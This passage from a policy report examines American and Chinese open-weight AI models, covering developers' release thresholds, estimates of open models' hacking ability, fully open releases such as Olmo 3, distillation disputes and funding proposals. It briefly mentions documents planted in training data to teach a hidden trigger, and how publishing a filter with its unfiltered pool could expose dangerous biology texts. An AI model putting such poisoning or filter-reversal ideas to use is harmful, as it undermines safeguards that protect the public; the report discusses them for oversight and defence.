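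Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced those rules in 2026, considers whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. A model can meet that test even if other models already offer the same help. For cyberattacks, Meta compares the cost and time of an attack with what would be feasible without frontier AI, a baseline that Chinese releases cannot raise. One of the two routes to a Critical rating still includes the phrase "uniquely enable". But a model that avoided that rating because a rival already offered the same capability could still be rated High, and Meta could then deploy it only after reducing the risk to moderate or lower. Meta applies the same standards to open and closed releases.

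OpenAI's rules are also changing. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages severe risks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming closed model, might warrant a Critical rating in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the rating and still used the existing thresholds.

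Such monitoring is impossible once people have the weights, so the most important part of the rewrite for open models will be whether OpenAI keeps, changes or removes the clause on rivals.

### How high the baseline is now

The relative test has become much easier to pass since August 2025, at least in cybersecurity. In OpenAI's tests that summer, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. A year later, Kimi K3 could complete a simulated attack on a company network, though not reliably. The simulations differed, so the results are not strictly comparable, but the improvement is too large to dismiss. An American company could now release a model far better at hacking than gpt-oss and truthfully say that it added little to what was already available.

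*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that the best open models trailed the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, and also ran longer simulated attacks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and one released nearly seven months earlier on the simulations. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks but did worse in the main simulation than a seven-month-old Claude model that had not been among the leaders.

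AISI trusts the simulations less because it has only a few. It also thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open models, since it did not try to get the best possible performance from each. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were unusually large advances in April 2026. AISI says it cannot predict from its results whether open models will repeat those advances.

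The baseline has risen unevenly. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, including at hacking. Two large advances followed in the summer of 2026. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out in June, and Kimi K3 overtook it in July. UK AISI and CAISI tested both models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, measuring how far each model got toward exploiting them. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

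K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable closed models did so on 20 of them on average. The size of an increase in the overall score is a poor guide to danger, because a model that turned a few of K3's partial exploits into complete ones might score only slightly higher but be much more useful to an attacker. Whoever sets a release threshold therefore has to specify which abilities matter, as well as how large an increase in the overall score is acceptable.

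A developer also can't use a model's general ranking to show that its hacking ability is already available elsewhere. Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag is for general capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in hacking for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring open model on the institute's index of hacking ability. An American model that only matched the best Chinese one in general ability could still add a lot to what hackers can do.

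Closed models have meanwhile moved further ahead of K3. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network, called Zero Energy, has stronger security than the one K3 attacked, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open model could reach this level in the first half of 2027. A purely relative rule would then allow American companies to publish models that could do the same.

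These estimates concern hacking, whereas OpenAI's relative test for gpt-oss concerned biology. AISI warns against using its results to infer other abilities, so the estimates don't show how much biological help an American company could add to what Chinese models already provide.

### Whether any American threshold has moved

No American developer seems to have publicly raised a fixed limit on open weights because of a Chinese model. OpenAI found gpt-oss to be below its limit, and Meta's new wording makes it harder to justify a release by pointing to a rival. The most plausible possible example is OpenAI's revision of April 2025. According to Fortune, the company had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. After the revision, it would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards. The revision also added the clause on rivals.

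DeepSeek had released R1 three months earlier, so the timing is consistent with a response to Chinese competition. But the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change is smaller than it sounds. The clause doesn't mention China or open weights, and OpenAI could equally have written it with closed American competitors in mind. OpenAI's stated reasons for the revision included the need to plan safeguards further ahead and to test more frequent releases. These apply at least as well to its closed products, which it updates much more often than it publishes weights.

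Some officials want Chinese capability to set the standard. David Sacks sees no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle easily, which amounts to the relative test with no upper limit. The federal government has no release threshold for open weights that he could ask it to raise, so any such pressure falls on the companies' own rules.

American open models could also become more capable for reasons that have little to do with marginal risk. OpenAI's commercial interests explain the capability of gpt-oss fairly well. The larger gpt-oss model came close to o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI already sold, and was weaker than o3. A company can give away a model close to its cheaper products while charging for its best ones, and as the best ones improve, it can afford to give away more capable models. This would raise the level of American releases even if China published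 nothing. Falling training costs would have a similar effect, because more companies could afford to train and publish a model of a given ability.

The law mostly counteracts competitive pressure to release more capable models. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and justify any material change. OpenAI's May 2026 document explains how the company's practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice. A company could still raise its threshold, but doing so quietly would be harder. Legal pressure may also partly explain why Meta's wording became stricter while competition from China was increasing.

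Companies might also raise a threshold because experience showed it was too low. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, argues that GLM-5.3 reached the hacking ability that made Claude Mythos so alarming in April, and that its release caused little publicly visible change in the first month. He had concluded that an open-weight Mythos would have been more like an acceleration of existing risks than a sudden jump. By the end of October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, he largely stood by this but admitted he was nervous. A month or two is a short time to judge by, particularly since attackers may need longer to turn a new flaw into a working attack.

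If Lambert is right, a company could reasonably allow more hacking ability in its open models than before. This might look like a ratchet from the outside, because the evidence would come from a Chinese release, but the company's reasons would be different. Evidence that GLM-5.3 had done little harm would be a good argument for a higher threshold, whereas the model's availability alone would not be.

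OpenAI would face this choice if it tried to match GLM-5.3 with an open model. Its High threshold in cybersecurity includes automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Lambert describes how researchers used GLM-5.3 to find a flaw in Firefox and build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it. An American model with the same ability would probably count as High. OpenAI could try to remove the ability, which would make the model somewhat worse at programming, or it could keep the weights private. If it published the weights under the clause about rivals, its own rules would require it to say so.

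## Fully open models and models that release only weights

OpenAI says it roughly halved several sets of biology data when it trained gpt-oss. Nobody outside the company can check this, because OpenAI published the model's weights but not its training data. Ai2 released Olmo 3 with its training data in November 2025, so anyone can search the text the model learned from.

Most American advocates of open models would be satisfied with more weights-only releases like gpt-oss, while the ATOM Project wants more fully open ones like Olmo 3. The difference matters most to scientists and to buyers who need to trust a model. It may also affect how much American developers give away to China.

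### What each part of a release allows

A hospital that adapts an open model to summarise patients' notes needs only the weights.

With the training data, the hospital could also check whether the questions from a medical exam the model did well on were in that data. Without the data, researchers usually reword the questions and see whether the score changes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that contamination is difficult to prove and that even a large change does not confirm it. A publisher could search the same data for its textbooks, and a security agency could look for documents that someone had planted to teach the model a hidden trigger. The agency would have the hardest task because it would need some idea of what the planted documents looked like.

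Code and checkpoints help explain where a behaviour came from. If a model kept confusing two drugs, a researcher could test the checkpoints in order, find when the mistake first appeared and examine the training data used just before that point. The researcher could then remove the suspect documents, retrain from the last checkpoint without the mistake and see whether it came back.

Publishing a dataset does not prove that the developer trained the model on it, or only on it. Retraining the whole model would be the surest check but would take the most compute. With checkpoints, a researcher can use less compute by repeating a short stretch of training and seeing whether the result closely matches the next checkpoint.

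### Olmo 3 and its rivals

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 published the text it used at every stage of training, along with intermediate checkpoints, training logs and its code. The first and longest stage used about 5.9 trillion tokens, chosen from a pool of 9 trillion that Ai2 also published. Academics who cannot afford to process trillions of tokens can use a sample of 150 billion.

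Ai2 trained the larger model on 5.5 trillion tokens with up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 GPUs, about a tenth of the number the ATOM Project recommends for one lab. The work took about 56 days and would have cost $2.75 million at two dollars an hour per GPU. That figure leaves out the earlier experiments on smaller models that Ai2 used to plan the work. Ai2 later spent three weeks on reinforcement learning with 224 GPUs, which would have cost roughly $226,000 at the same rate, to produce an improved version called Olmo 3.1 Think.

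| Test (score out of 100) | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B | Qwen 3 VL 32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 78.1 | 70.9 | 78.8 | 22.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 84.8 | 39.0 |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 80.1 | 88.3 | 96.1 | 24.8 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 57.5 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 45.0 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 68.1 | 37.3 | 55.1 | 31.3 |

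Olmo beat Qwen 3 32B on seven of Ai2's 16 tests and the newer Qwen 3 VL 32B on five, after training on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3. Google's Gemma 3 scored low largely because it does not reason at length before answering. Ai2 chose the tests, and Olmo's biggest win was in following precise instructions, a skill that improved greatly during the three extra weeks. Even so, Ai2, a non-profit, came close to matching Alibaba's models at this size.

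Olmo 3 has probably fallen behind, because Alibaba has since released Qwen3.8. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, wrote in *Olmo 3* on Interconnects that fully open models must be competitive and cannot just replicate models from 6 to 12 months earlier. That standard is hard for a non-profit to meet, and some research doesn't require it, since scientists can learn a lot about training from a model that few businesses would choose.

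Fully open models, like open-weight models, are developed both in the United States and abroad. Stanford's Marin has a base model with 32 billion parameters that scored 49.3 on Ai2's mathematics tests, compared with 61.9 for Olmo's, but it did slightly better at answering general questions. K2-V2, from a university in Abu Dhabi, scored 72.9 in mathematics with more than twice as many parameters.

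### What happened when Ai2 removed leaked test questions

Before the final stages of training, Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on about 100 billion tokens of carefully chosen text to improve skills such as mathematics and programming. When it searched this text for questions from its own tests, it found whole tests in some datasets. It then compared a model trained on a cleaned version with one trained on the same amount of uncleaned data.

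Removing the leaked material substantially lowered the model's score on DROP, a reading test, but raised its score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, all of which had leaked. The Marin team had seen the same effect on GSM8K in its own model, and thought the leaked questions were in a different format from the test.

A leaked test does not always inflate a score. Wu and colleagues showed that Qwen had memorised test problems, but they could not train a second Qwen without those problems to measure the effect on its scores. Ai2's comparison is also limited, because Ai2 removed more than 60,000 DROP examples, including some intended for training, so the model lost legitimate training data as well as leaked answers.

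Ai2 also repeated on Olmo 3 the experiment in which random rewards had raised Qwen's scores. Olmo 3's scores stayed flat or fell, which Ai2 takes as evidence that its data cleaning worked. The search of the data is better evidence, because random rewards had also done little for Olmo 2 in the original experiment.

Olmo's checkpoints have allowed outsiders to go further. *Probe with Participation Trophies* trained an earlier and a later checkpoint of Olmo 2 on the same saved answers with the same random rewards, and the results differed. Luck in which answers earned a reward could not explain this, so the cause had to be something the model had learned between the two checkpoints. Nobody outside Alibaba could do this with Qwen unless the company published similar checkpoints.

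In August 2026, Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* described a study that traced Olmo's social reasoning to its training data. Writing with a lot of dialogue and personal interaction had an outsized influence. Developers could use a finding like this to choose better data, but they could not have learned it by studying the weights alone.

### Nemotron 3 and gpt-oss

Nvidia publishes less than Ai2 but far more than OpenAI. The table compares Olmo 3, gpt-oss and Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 31.6 billion parameters.

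| Part | Olmo 3 | Nemotron 3 Nano | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Base model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training data | All | Most | None |
| Training code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checkpoints from during training | Yes | No | No |

OpenAI chose not to release a base model for gpt-oss, so Nvidia's report, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), leaves gpt-oss out when it compares Nvidia's base model with Qwen's. The lack of a base model also limits scientists who study how a base model becomes an assistant.

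Nvidia trained Nano on 25 trillion tokens. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), it promised to release more than 10 trillion tokens of data for the whole family. These numbers aren't enough to calculate what share of Nano's data is public, since developers often train on good text more than once. Some of the published data also differs from Nano's training data. Nvidia noticed during training that its translated web pages included a lot of adverts and small talk, so it filtered that dataset again before publishing it and removed about 10.6% of the tokens. The filtering made the data less useful for investigating Nano, though it improved the data for training a new model.

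Most users do not seem to mind when a model is released without its training data. Ai2's more than 300 models and other releases had 33 million downloads in total by March 2026, according to GeekWire. The smaller gpt-oss model alone had more than twice as many by late May.

### Why few developers publish their data

Nvidia says it holds some data back because of licensing. It publishes only data it has the right to redistribute. For example, a company may have a licence to train on a newspaper's archive without permission to redistribute it.

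Copyright is a larger worry when a developer never licensed the data. In 2023 the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta over the first Llama model, relying partly on Meta's paper, which had named a dataset that contained pirated books. Meta disclosed much less about Llama 2. Keeping training data secret doesn't remove the risk, though. Anthropic did not publish its training data but agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books.

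Data is also one of the main differences between rival companies' models, since many of them use similar designs and chips. Nvidia can share more of its data because it sells chips to the companies that would use it. OpenAI sells access to its models, so releasing its data would directly help its competitors.

The cost of publishing training data is a weaker explanation for withholding it. At about four bytes per token, Ai2's pool of 9 trillion tokens would take up around 36 terabytes, which is cheap to store compared with the cost of training. Checking the data and removing personal information takes more work. A company may also prefer not to let outsiders find its mistakes. Ai2 found that much of the leaked test material in its own data came from existing public collections, including Nvidia's Nemotron. Ai2 could trace the problem there because Nvidia had published the data. A company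 with the same problem would have protected its reputation by keeping its data private.

### How much openness helps China

A Chinese company can download Olmo's data as easily as an American university can. Ai2's account of what worked may be more useful to the company than the text, much of which comes from the public web. In one experiment, Ai2 added the special markers that separate chat turns to Olmo's data too early. The model began to print them in its answers, and its score on GSM8K fell from 49 to 0. Anyone who reads the report can avoid that mistake without repeating the experiment.

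Most Chinese developers do not publish their training data, so it is hard to tell how much American data they use. Alibaba probably has little to learn from Olmo 3 about models of that size, but it would have much more to learn from a fully open American model that was better than its own. The conflict between full openness and national advantage would therefore grow if the ATOM Project succeeded. Lambert's original plan, to have fully open models match the best models of two years earlier, would have limited the problem by giving away mostly older knowledge.

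American developers also use ideas and text from Chinese ones. Ai2 based its reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's GRPO and added improvements from a ByteDance method. It also used DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Qwen 3 to write much of the reasoning that Olmo 3 learned to imitate.

Nvidia relied on Chinese models even more heavily. It used Qwen to rewrite web pages in clearer or more varied language, which produced 2.1 trillion of the roughly 2.5 trillion new tokens from the web for Nano. This web data is one of the largest American contributions to open training data.

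Training American models on the output of Chinese models could carry Chinese political positions into them. Ai2 tried to prevent this by removing examples with too many Chinese characters or with "Chinese political values" in their reasoning. Its filter may have missed some, but anyone can look for them because the data is public. A buyer of a closed or weights-only American model would not know whether its developer had trained it on Chinese models' output, or had filtered that output.

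### Whether published data makes models safer

Outsiders need to see a model's training data to verify that its developer filtered out dangerous material. If OpenAI had published gpt-oss's biology data, independent biologists could have looked for dangerous papers the company had failed to remove.

Publishing too much could defeat a filter that removes dangerous biology documents from training data. If a developer published both its unfiltered pool and the filter, an attacker could run the filter on the pool and keep everything it rejected. The documents might already be on the web, but the attacker would no longer have to collect them. Ai2's practice of publishing its pools would therefore be a bad example for a developer with a serious biology filter. Such a developer could publish only the filtered data, which would let outsiders look for documents the filter missed without giving them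 the ones it removed.

Releasing training recipes and code adds less danger than releasing weights. A criminal with a few million dollars could use the recipes and code to train a model like Olmo without safeguards, but could get a stronger one for far less money by fine-tuning Kimi or GLM. A fully open frontier model would be a greater risk because it could help a hostile government build its own frontier model.

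### Fully open work in late 2026

The US government supports fully open models mainly through the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research. In August 2025, the NSF and Nvidia awarded Ai2 a combined $152 million over five years to develop open models for science, according to Ai2's *NSF OMAI*. That is about $30 million a year, enough for many training runs like Olmo 3's but well below what Lambert thought necessary to match DeepSeek. The project's first computing cluster came online in May 2026, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026).

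Ai2 had lost many of its leaders by then. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March to work on larger models. Ai2's board chairman told GeekWire that "the cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary" and that a non-profit could hardly afford it. GeekWire later reported that at least ten former employees had joined Microsoft, including six of the 30 core contributors to Olmo 3. Ai2's main funder had also stopped providing an overall annual budget and begun asking for individual proposals.

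Ai2 is still releasing models, but its newest ones are small. On 30 November it released Olmicro, five base models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, which it presents as a way to study how abilities develop as models grow. A research agent with 4 billion parameters followed the next day (Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*). These models suit academics with little computing power, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better choice for difficult work. In October, Ai2 released software for training much larger models, so it may not have given up on building them.

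Nvidia is now the most likely source of a large American model with published data. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) reports that the company was developing a trillion-parameter version of Nemotron 4 to challenge the best open models. The first model in the family is due in early 2027. At the announcement on 1 December, Nvidia's Kari Briski called open models vital to American leadership, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026). Nvidia's partners in the project, however, include the French company Mistral. Briski also said that companies would be able to use Nvidia's training datasets, but licensing may again limit what Nvidia can publish.

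### Which goals need the data

Good weights are enough for American models to gain influence, and publishing the training data would help Alibaba build a better competing model. Weights are also enough for defence against hackers, since Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack on its systems without knowing what data the model was trained on.

Weights also provide most of the protection against an interrupted supply, but in the longer term, data and code help others build the next model. If Ai2 closed, another laboratory could continue developing Olmo from its checkpoints with the same data, whereas no one could do this with gpt-oss if OpenAI stopped developing it.

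Research on training is the goal that most clearly requires full openness, but the models used do not have to outperform Chinese ones. Ai2's comparison of clean and leaked data would have been just as informative if Olmo had scored ten points lower. The models must still be large enough to show the behaviour being studied, and research on advanced agents may soon require much more than 32 billion parameters.

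A defence ministry worried about material planted in a model's training data has good reason to insist on seeing that data, and so does a government that wants to confirm that the developer removed information about dangerous biology. Either could inspect the data without the developer publishing it, but independent scientists would then have to trust the inspectors.

Better American open-weight models could also make fully open models less dependent on China. Ai2 used Qwen partly because few other models showed their full reasoning. An American company could offer an alternative by publishing a strong model that shows its full reasoning and letting others train on its answers, while still keeping its own data private.

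## Who would pay for competitive American open models

A company that publishes a model's weights lets competitors sell the model without paying to train it. Suppose a company spends $100 million on training and expects to process 100 trillion tokens for customers before a better model comes out. If running the model costs $1 per million tokens, the company has to charge $2 per million to break even. A hosting firm that downloads the weights has no training costs to recover, so it can make a profit at $1.10.

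The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* argues that Chinese models win largely on price because competition among hosts pushes prices toward the cost of computing. Users benefit, but the developer still has to find the $100 million. It can demand payment from large hosts, as Moonshot does in Kimi K3's licence, or sell access for a while before publishing the weights. Most American developers of open models depend more on profits from another business or on investors who hope for profits later.

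### Companies with another source of income

Nvidia can most easily afford to give models away. It made a profit of about $120 billion in the financial year ending in January 2026. Even $500 million, the top of Lambert's original estimate for matching DeepSeek, would be less than two days' profit. Nvidia has a lasting reason to support open models because it sells chips, but it has less reason to beat the Chinese ones, since most of those also run best on its hardware. Amazon, which develops Ergo, is in a similar position because it charges for hosting models.

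*Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Nemotron was the highest-ranked American open model on OpenRouter in early October 2026, in sixth place. The next American open model was OpenAI's gpt-oss, in 19th. OpenAI can fund open models from sales of its closed ones, but every improvement to the free open models makes the closed ones harder to sell.

Meta has repeatedly changed direction on open weights. Earlier in 2026 it withheld the weights of its new Muse Spark model, citing safety, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. It launched Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August, again as a closed model. On 10 August it promised to publish the weights and released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends Glimmer for agents that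 run on a person's own computer. Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence allows free commercial use.

Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, interprets the change as a way for Meta to reach people on hardware it doesn't control. Sunil (2026), in *Meta to release new AI model’s weights*, quotes Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint making a similar point. A small model on someone's laptop costs Meta nothing to run and competes with Google and Microsoft on the user's device. Shah also saw an "insatiable demand" for non-Chinese open models.

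Meta published the larger model as Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven companies that offered access to it the same day. Two high-end Apple desktop computers can hold the whole model, so some customers won't need to pay anyone for access. But Meta had kept Muse Spark 1.2 to itself for 71 days before the release, and the licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many but not all developers use the model for free. The delay and the licence terms should help Meta recover some of its costs. Meta described Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model, but Amazon's Ergo led Raschka's comparison by early December, less than two months later.

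The American models are all much smaller than Moonshot's best:

| Developer | Model | Weights public | Parameters (billions) | Used at a time (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 117 | 5 |
| Arcee | Trinity Large | January 2026 | 400 | 13 |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | 816 | 42 |
| Reflection | Beam | October 2026 | 501 | 23 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2,800 | 104 |

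A smaller model costs less to train and run, which helps a developer that is short of money, but it usually can't do as much. Nvidia's planned trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 would narrow the difference in size between American and Chinese open models.

### Start-ups that have to live off their models

Reflection AI, which two former Google DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, has no older business to pay for its models. But it has rich investors, including Nvidia, and a valuation of $25 billion. Forlini reports that over the summer of 2026 the company agreed to buy $6.3 billion of computing from SpaceX and another $1 billion from the cloud company Nebius. The SpaceX deal is for Nvidia chips, so some of Nvidia's investment may support demand for its own products.

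Staying competitive costs far more than a model's final training run. *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Beam's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, took under four weeks on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Reinforcement learning then took four weeks on 10,500 chips. If a GB300 rents for four dollars an hour, the two runs cost about $45 million, less than 1% of the SpaceX contract. The rest of the computing has to cover experiments, failed attempts, customers' requests and the next model.

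In Reflection's own tests, its model Beam performed about as well as Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai had already replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 when Reflection published Beam's weights on 16 October. On a set of tasks in a computer terminal, Beam scored 80.1 and Kimi K3 scored 88.3. Beam's main advantage is efficiency. Reflection estimates that it matches GLM-5.2 at reasoning with a quarter to a third of the computing. That should attract users, but any host that downloads Beam gets the same efficiency.

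Reflection therefore needs to sell something that a host can't copy. It could adapt Beam for large customers or support government systems, and it already has agreements to supply the Energy Department and the Pentagon. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* that the company also released fine-tuning recipes and tools for measuring how customisation affects Beam's abilities and safeguards. These help customers adapt Beam themselves, which encourages adoption but may reduce Reflection's income.

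Arcee, a much smaller start-up, bet much of its remaining cash on Trinity Large in late 2025. The 33-day pretraining run succeeded, but OODA Loop's *The Race to Build an American Alternative to Cheap AI From China* notes that venture capitalists still question how much revenue companies like Arcee and Reflection can earn. A company in that position can't guarantee a better model next year, and customers leaving Chinese models for a safer supply have reason to care about that.

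Thinking Machines earns money from its fine-tuning service, Tinker, and from its Inkling models. According to SmarterX, the company's release policy, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, is to offer a model first through a monitored online interface and publish the weights only when the evidence supports it. The policy is intended for safety, but it also makes Thinking Machines the only seller until the weights come out, as Meta was for 71 days. Delay may be one of the few safety measures that help pay for an open model, provided the model isn't out of date when the developer publishes it.

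Chinese start-ups have the same difficulty as Reflection, and they are also short of chips. Publishing their weights wins them foreign users who would never send data to an unfamiliar company in Beijing. Alibaba is more like Amazon, since a popular Qwen model can bring customers to its cloud service. DeepSeek's price rise in August and the fees in Kimi K3's licence suggest that Chinese developers also need more income than free weights bring them.

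### The dispute over distillation

Learning from a stronger model can save a developer a lot of money. Sequoia Capital explains that the saving comes in post-training, where the developer can train on the stronger model's examples of good work instead of relying on expensive trial and error.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for most of the exchanges, and DeepSeek for about 150,000. White House officials also accused Moonshot in July, and the security agencies issued their advisory in September.

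Moonshot denied the July accusation. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* credits the model to local talent and efficient engineering rather than massive computing power. These replies don't settle much, because a standard technique can still involve fraudulent accounts, and a well-engineered model may also have learned from Claude.

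People also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The amount of data supports the second view. If Anthropic's 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they came to 32 billion tokens, roughly 0.1% of the 23.8 trillion on which Reflection pretrained Beam. Even if they were ten times as long, Claude could not have supplied most of the information in the Chinese models.

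But post-training needs much less data than pretraining, so a few billion tokens of expert work could make a big difference. Sequoia thinks distillation may account for a small share of a Chinese model's ability but a meaningful share of its lead over American open models. That is plausible, though nobody outside the Chinese companies can check it by training the same model with and without the distilled examples.

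American start-ups can't legally take the same shortcut, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using GPT's or Claude's outputs to build competing models. A company in California is also much easier to sue than one in Beijing. Sequoia points out that Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 early in Inkling's post-training, which it could do legally. If Kimi had been trained on Claude's outputs, Thinking Machines was indirectly training on an American model. Stricter enforcement against Chinese distillation might slow Moonshot down, but it would also leave Thinking Machines with a weaker model to get training data from.

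The terms hurt some American developers more than others. Meta could distil Glimmer from its own larger model, but Arcee has no closed frontier model of its own to distil. Zuckerberg still wants looser rules on distillation, and he also complains that American labs "have to comply with many additional restrictions on training data", as Sunil reports. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books shows that training data carries a real legal risk, but looser rules on data would help closed American models as much as open ones.

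### The Energy Department's science models

On 7 August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, a programme to produce open-weight models for scientific research. The department invited companies, universities and laboratories to contribute models, data and expertise, but announced no budget. Arcee is developing the first model, Genesis-Science-1.

According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), government scientists will supply data, define realistic tasks and judge the results. This could be valuable, because records such as the logs of partly completed simulations are hard for a company to get elsewhere. But Arcee has to secure the computing and train the model, so it will bear the largest cost, and the start-up had recently risked much of its cash on a single training run. Reflection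 got better terms in an earlier agreement with the department. It will supply the national laboratories with customisable models and use the department's computing for their joint work, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission*.

The Department of Energy asks for transparent provenance, which could help a laboratory tell whether a contributed model had learned from Kimi. The department also reviews contributions in five stages, including one on legal rights and data handling. Arcee plans to run the model's tools in isolated environments and have people approve decisions about safety, security and publication. These precautions are sensible inside a laboratory, but they belong to the software around the model, and anyone who downloads the weights can run them without that software. Since the department wants the models to help with biology, testing them for dangerous biological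 knowledge before release would protect the public more.

Genesis-Science-1 may reduce scientists' dependence on Chinese models if it is good enough. But a programme that makes models for laboratories will do little to replace Qwen in other uses, such as customer service at Airbnb.

### Paying for results or buying the models

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, if someone makes one that meets agreed conditions. Several governments and the Gates Foundation used a $1.5 billion commitment to persuade manufacturers to supply pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries. The United States could promise $500 million for open models that reached a certain level of ability, came with a permissive licence and passed safety tests, and taxpayers would pay nothing if no model qualified.

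Donors paid the vaccine makers for each dose, but the government needs only one copy of a model's weights, so the commitment would work more like a prize. The target would be hard to set. A developer that aimed to match Kimi K3 in July would have been behind K3.1 Pro in November. Tying the prize to the best Chinese model would solve that problem, but it would also pay American companies to raise the capability of open models whenever China did. The government would also need to set a fixed safety limit and refuse to pay for any model that exceeded it.

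A prize also comes only after the developer has paid to build the model. Nvidia and Amazon could wait for the money, but they need it least. A start-up such as Arcee would have to persuade someone to lend against a prize it might never win. Paying developers in stages, as they meet smaller goals, would suit start-ups better, but the public would lose some money on projects that failed.

Under a procurement preference, federal agencies would choose American open models when they bought AI services. Senator Cotton and the House committees want to ban Chinese models in federal contract work, which would have a similar effect. A preference is easier to justify than a prize because the government would be paying for something it uses. However, an agency could rent Beam from any host, and Reflection might earn little from the sale. The preference would fund new models only if agencies bought customisation,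 support or future versions from the developer.

Agencies could also refuse to buy a model that failed a safety test. That would give developers a reason to test more before they publish, though it would not stop people from tampering with downloaded copies.

### Getting closed labs to share

Sequoia, which has invested in Reflection, wants companies like OpenAI and Anthropic to sell the right to train on their models' outputs. Verified companies in America and allied countries would pay for metered, audited access, and could publish the models they trained. Sellers could delay access to their newest models and withhold the most sensitive biological and hacking abilities. Sequoia suggests that if no voluntary market develops, the government might eventually make such access a condition of major AI contracts.

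Licensed distillation would cost taxpayers little and would remove a real disadvantage. But Anthropic would be teaching a competitor whose model any host could sell at close to cost, so it would probably ask a high price or refuse. Chinese companies could also download the resulting model and learn from it without a licence. Separating hacking from programming would be as hard in distillation as it is in training data.

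Closed labs have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against security threats and distillation without breaking antitrust law. The Manhattan Institute proposes requiring labs that use the protection to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. The institute thinks regular releases matter because developers can't plan around the occasional ones that American companies make now.

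The protection is probably worth something to the labs. An article in Just Security reports that the law is so unclear that company lawyers won't let researchers contact competitors directly about security problems. But regulators could remove much of that uncertainty by publishing guidance, and the labs would then have less reason to trade valuable models for a safe harbour.

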